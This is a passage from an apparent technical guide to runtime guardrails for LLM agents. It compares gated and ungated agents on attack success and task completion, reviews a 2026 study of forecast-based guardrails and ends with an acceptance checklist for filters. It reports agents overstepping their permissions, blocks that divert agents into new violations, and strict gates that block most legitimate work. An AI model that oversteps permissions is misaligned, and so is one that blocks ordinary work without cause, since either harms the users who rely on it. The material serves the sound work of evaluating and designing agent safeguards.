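| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the lenient gate could be due to chance.

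In a repeat of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. Ray concludes that blocking can divert an agent into a new attack. The evidence for this is weaker than the proof, because the ungated agent's results also varied between runs, with 45 successful attacks on these tasks in the first run and 38 in the second. Running the ungated agent twice on every task would show how many differences arise without any gate.

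When the filter is in use, the signs of a fault are long runs of rejections, abandoned tasks, and violations of a different rule soon after a block. *OSGuard* (2026) tests the same guardrail on isolated actions and in complete tasks, where the agent receives the reason for each block and has a limited number of retries. Claude Code's automatic mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

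### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Some guardrails use a second language model to forecast the consequences of an action. Unlike a behavioural model, the forecaster can be wrong about both the future and the rules. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements:

- The agent acts without forecasts.
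- The agent may ask for a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- A gate checks each eligible action against a forecast and returns blocked actions to the agent for revision.

They tested four agents on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In each case, the agent's own language model also made the forecasts. The digital tasks gave these scores out of 100, where the safety score falls when an agent oversteps its permissions:

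| Agent | Safety: none / advice / gate | Completion: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents here, so the support for the paper's title comes mainly from its other results. Optional advice made two agents less safe. In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents, with the largest drop for GLM (from 28.3% to 21.2%).

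The gate also multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, by 6.3 in the digital tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts to find out whether their content mattered. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital tasks:

| Feedback from the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
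| Original verdict with an unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and advice | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Four of the five kinds of tampering with the forecasts left the verdict on risk unchanged and altered only the explanation or other details, so the gate could still block the same actions. The persistent safety gains are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that agents do not use the forecasts faithfully. Completion fell, presumably because the agent no longer had the information it needed to correct a blocked action.

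Reversing the gate's verdicts is the more telling test. A gate that blocks actions it should allow and allows those it should block got the highest safety score of all, because the agent completed so little that it had few opportunities to overstep its permissions. The safety score alone is therefore not enough to choose a guardrail.

Trying each action in a copy of the environment did not remove the violations either. This shows what one action does, but not whether the agent's later actions will be safe. A one-step check on a car has the same limitation.

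### An acceptance checklist

Before a filter goes into service, its builder or an outside assessor should be able to confirm each of these points:

1. The documentation lists the rules, the source of every fact that the filter uses and every type of action that skips the check.
2. The model gives the correct verdict on traces that experts have labelled, and someone who knows the process has reviewed the steps it would have blocked in successful past cases.
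3. Every action in the target system's own records has a matching verdict or a documented exemption.
4. The violation count covers all exits, with an independent judge and enough independent cases for the rate that the organisation can tolerate (about 300 clean ones for 1%).
5. Test cases force a total rejection for each possible cause, and the fallback responds as intended.
6. The system reacts safely to missing, late and duplicate events, to an event that the model excludes and to a filter that stops responding.
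7. If a relevant fact changes between the verdict and the action, the action does not go ahead.
8. Paired runs with and without the filter, repeated to measure chance variation, show its effect on violations and task success.
9. The slowest decisions, including retries and the fallback, finish before their deadline.
10. For a fallible checker, the report gives misses and false blocks at the threshold actually in use, the number of known violations behind them and the results on cases that the developers had not seen.
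11. A named person receives alerts about rising fallback rates, repeated rejections and events that the model excludes, and repeats the tests whenever the rules, the predictor or the tools change.
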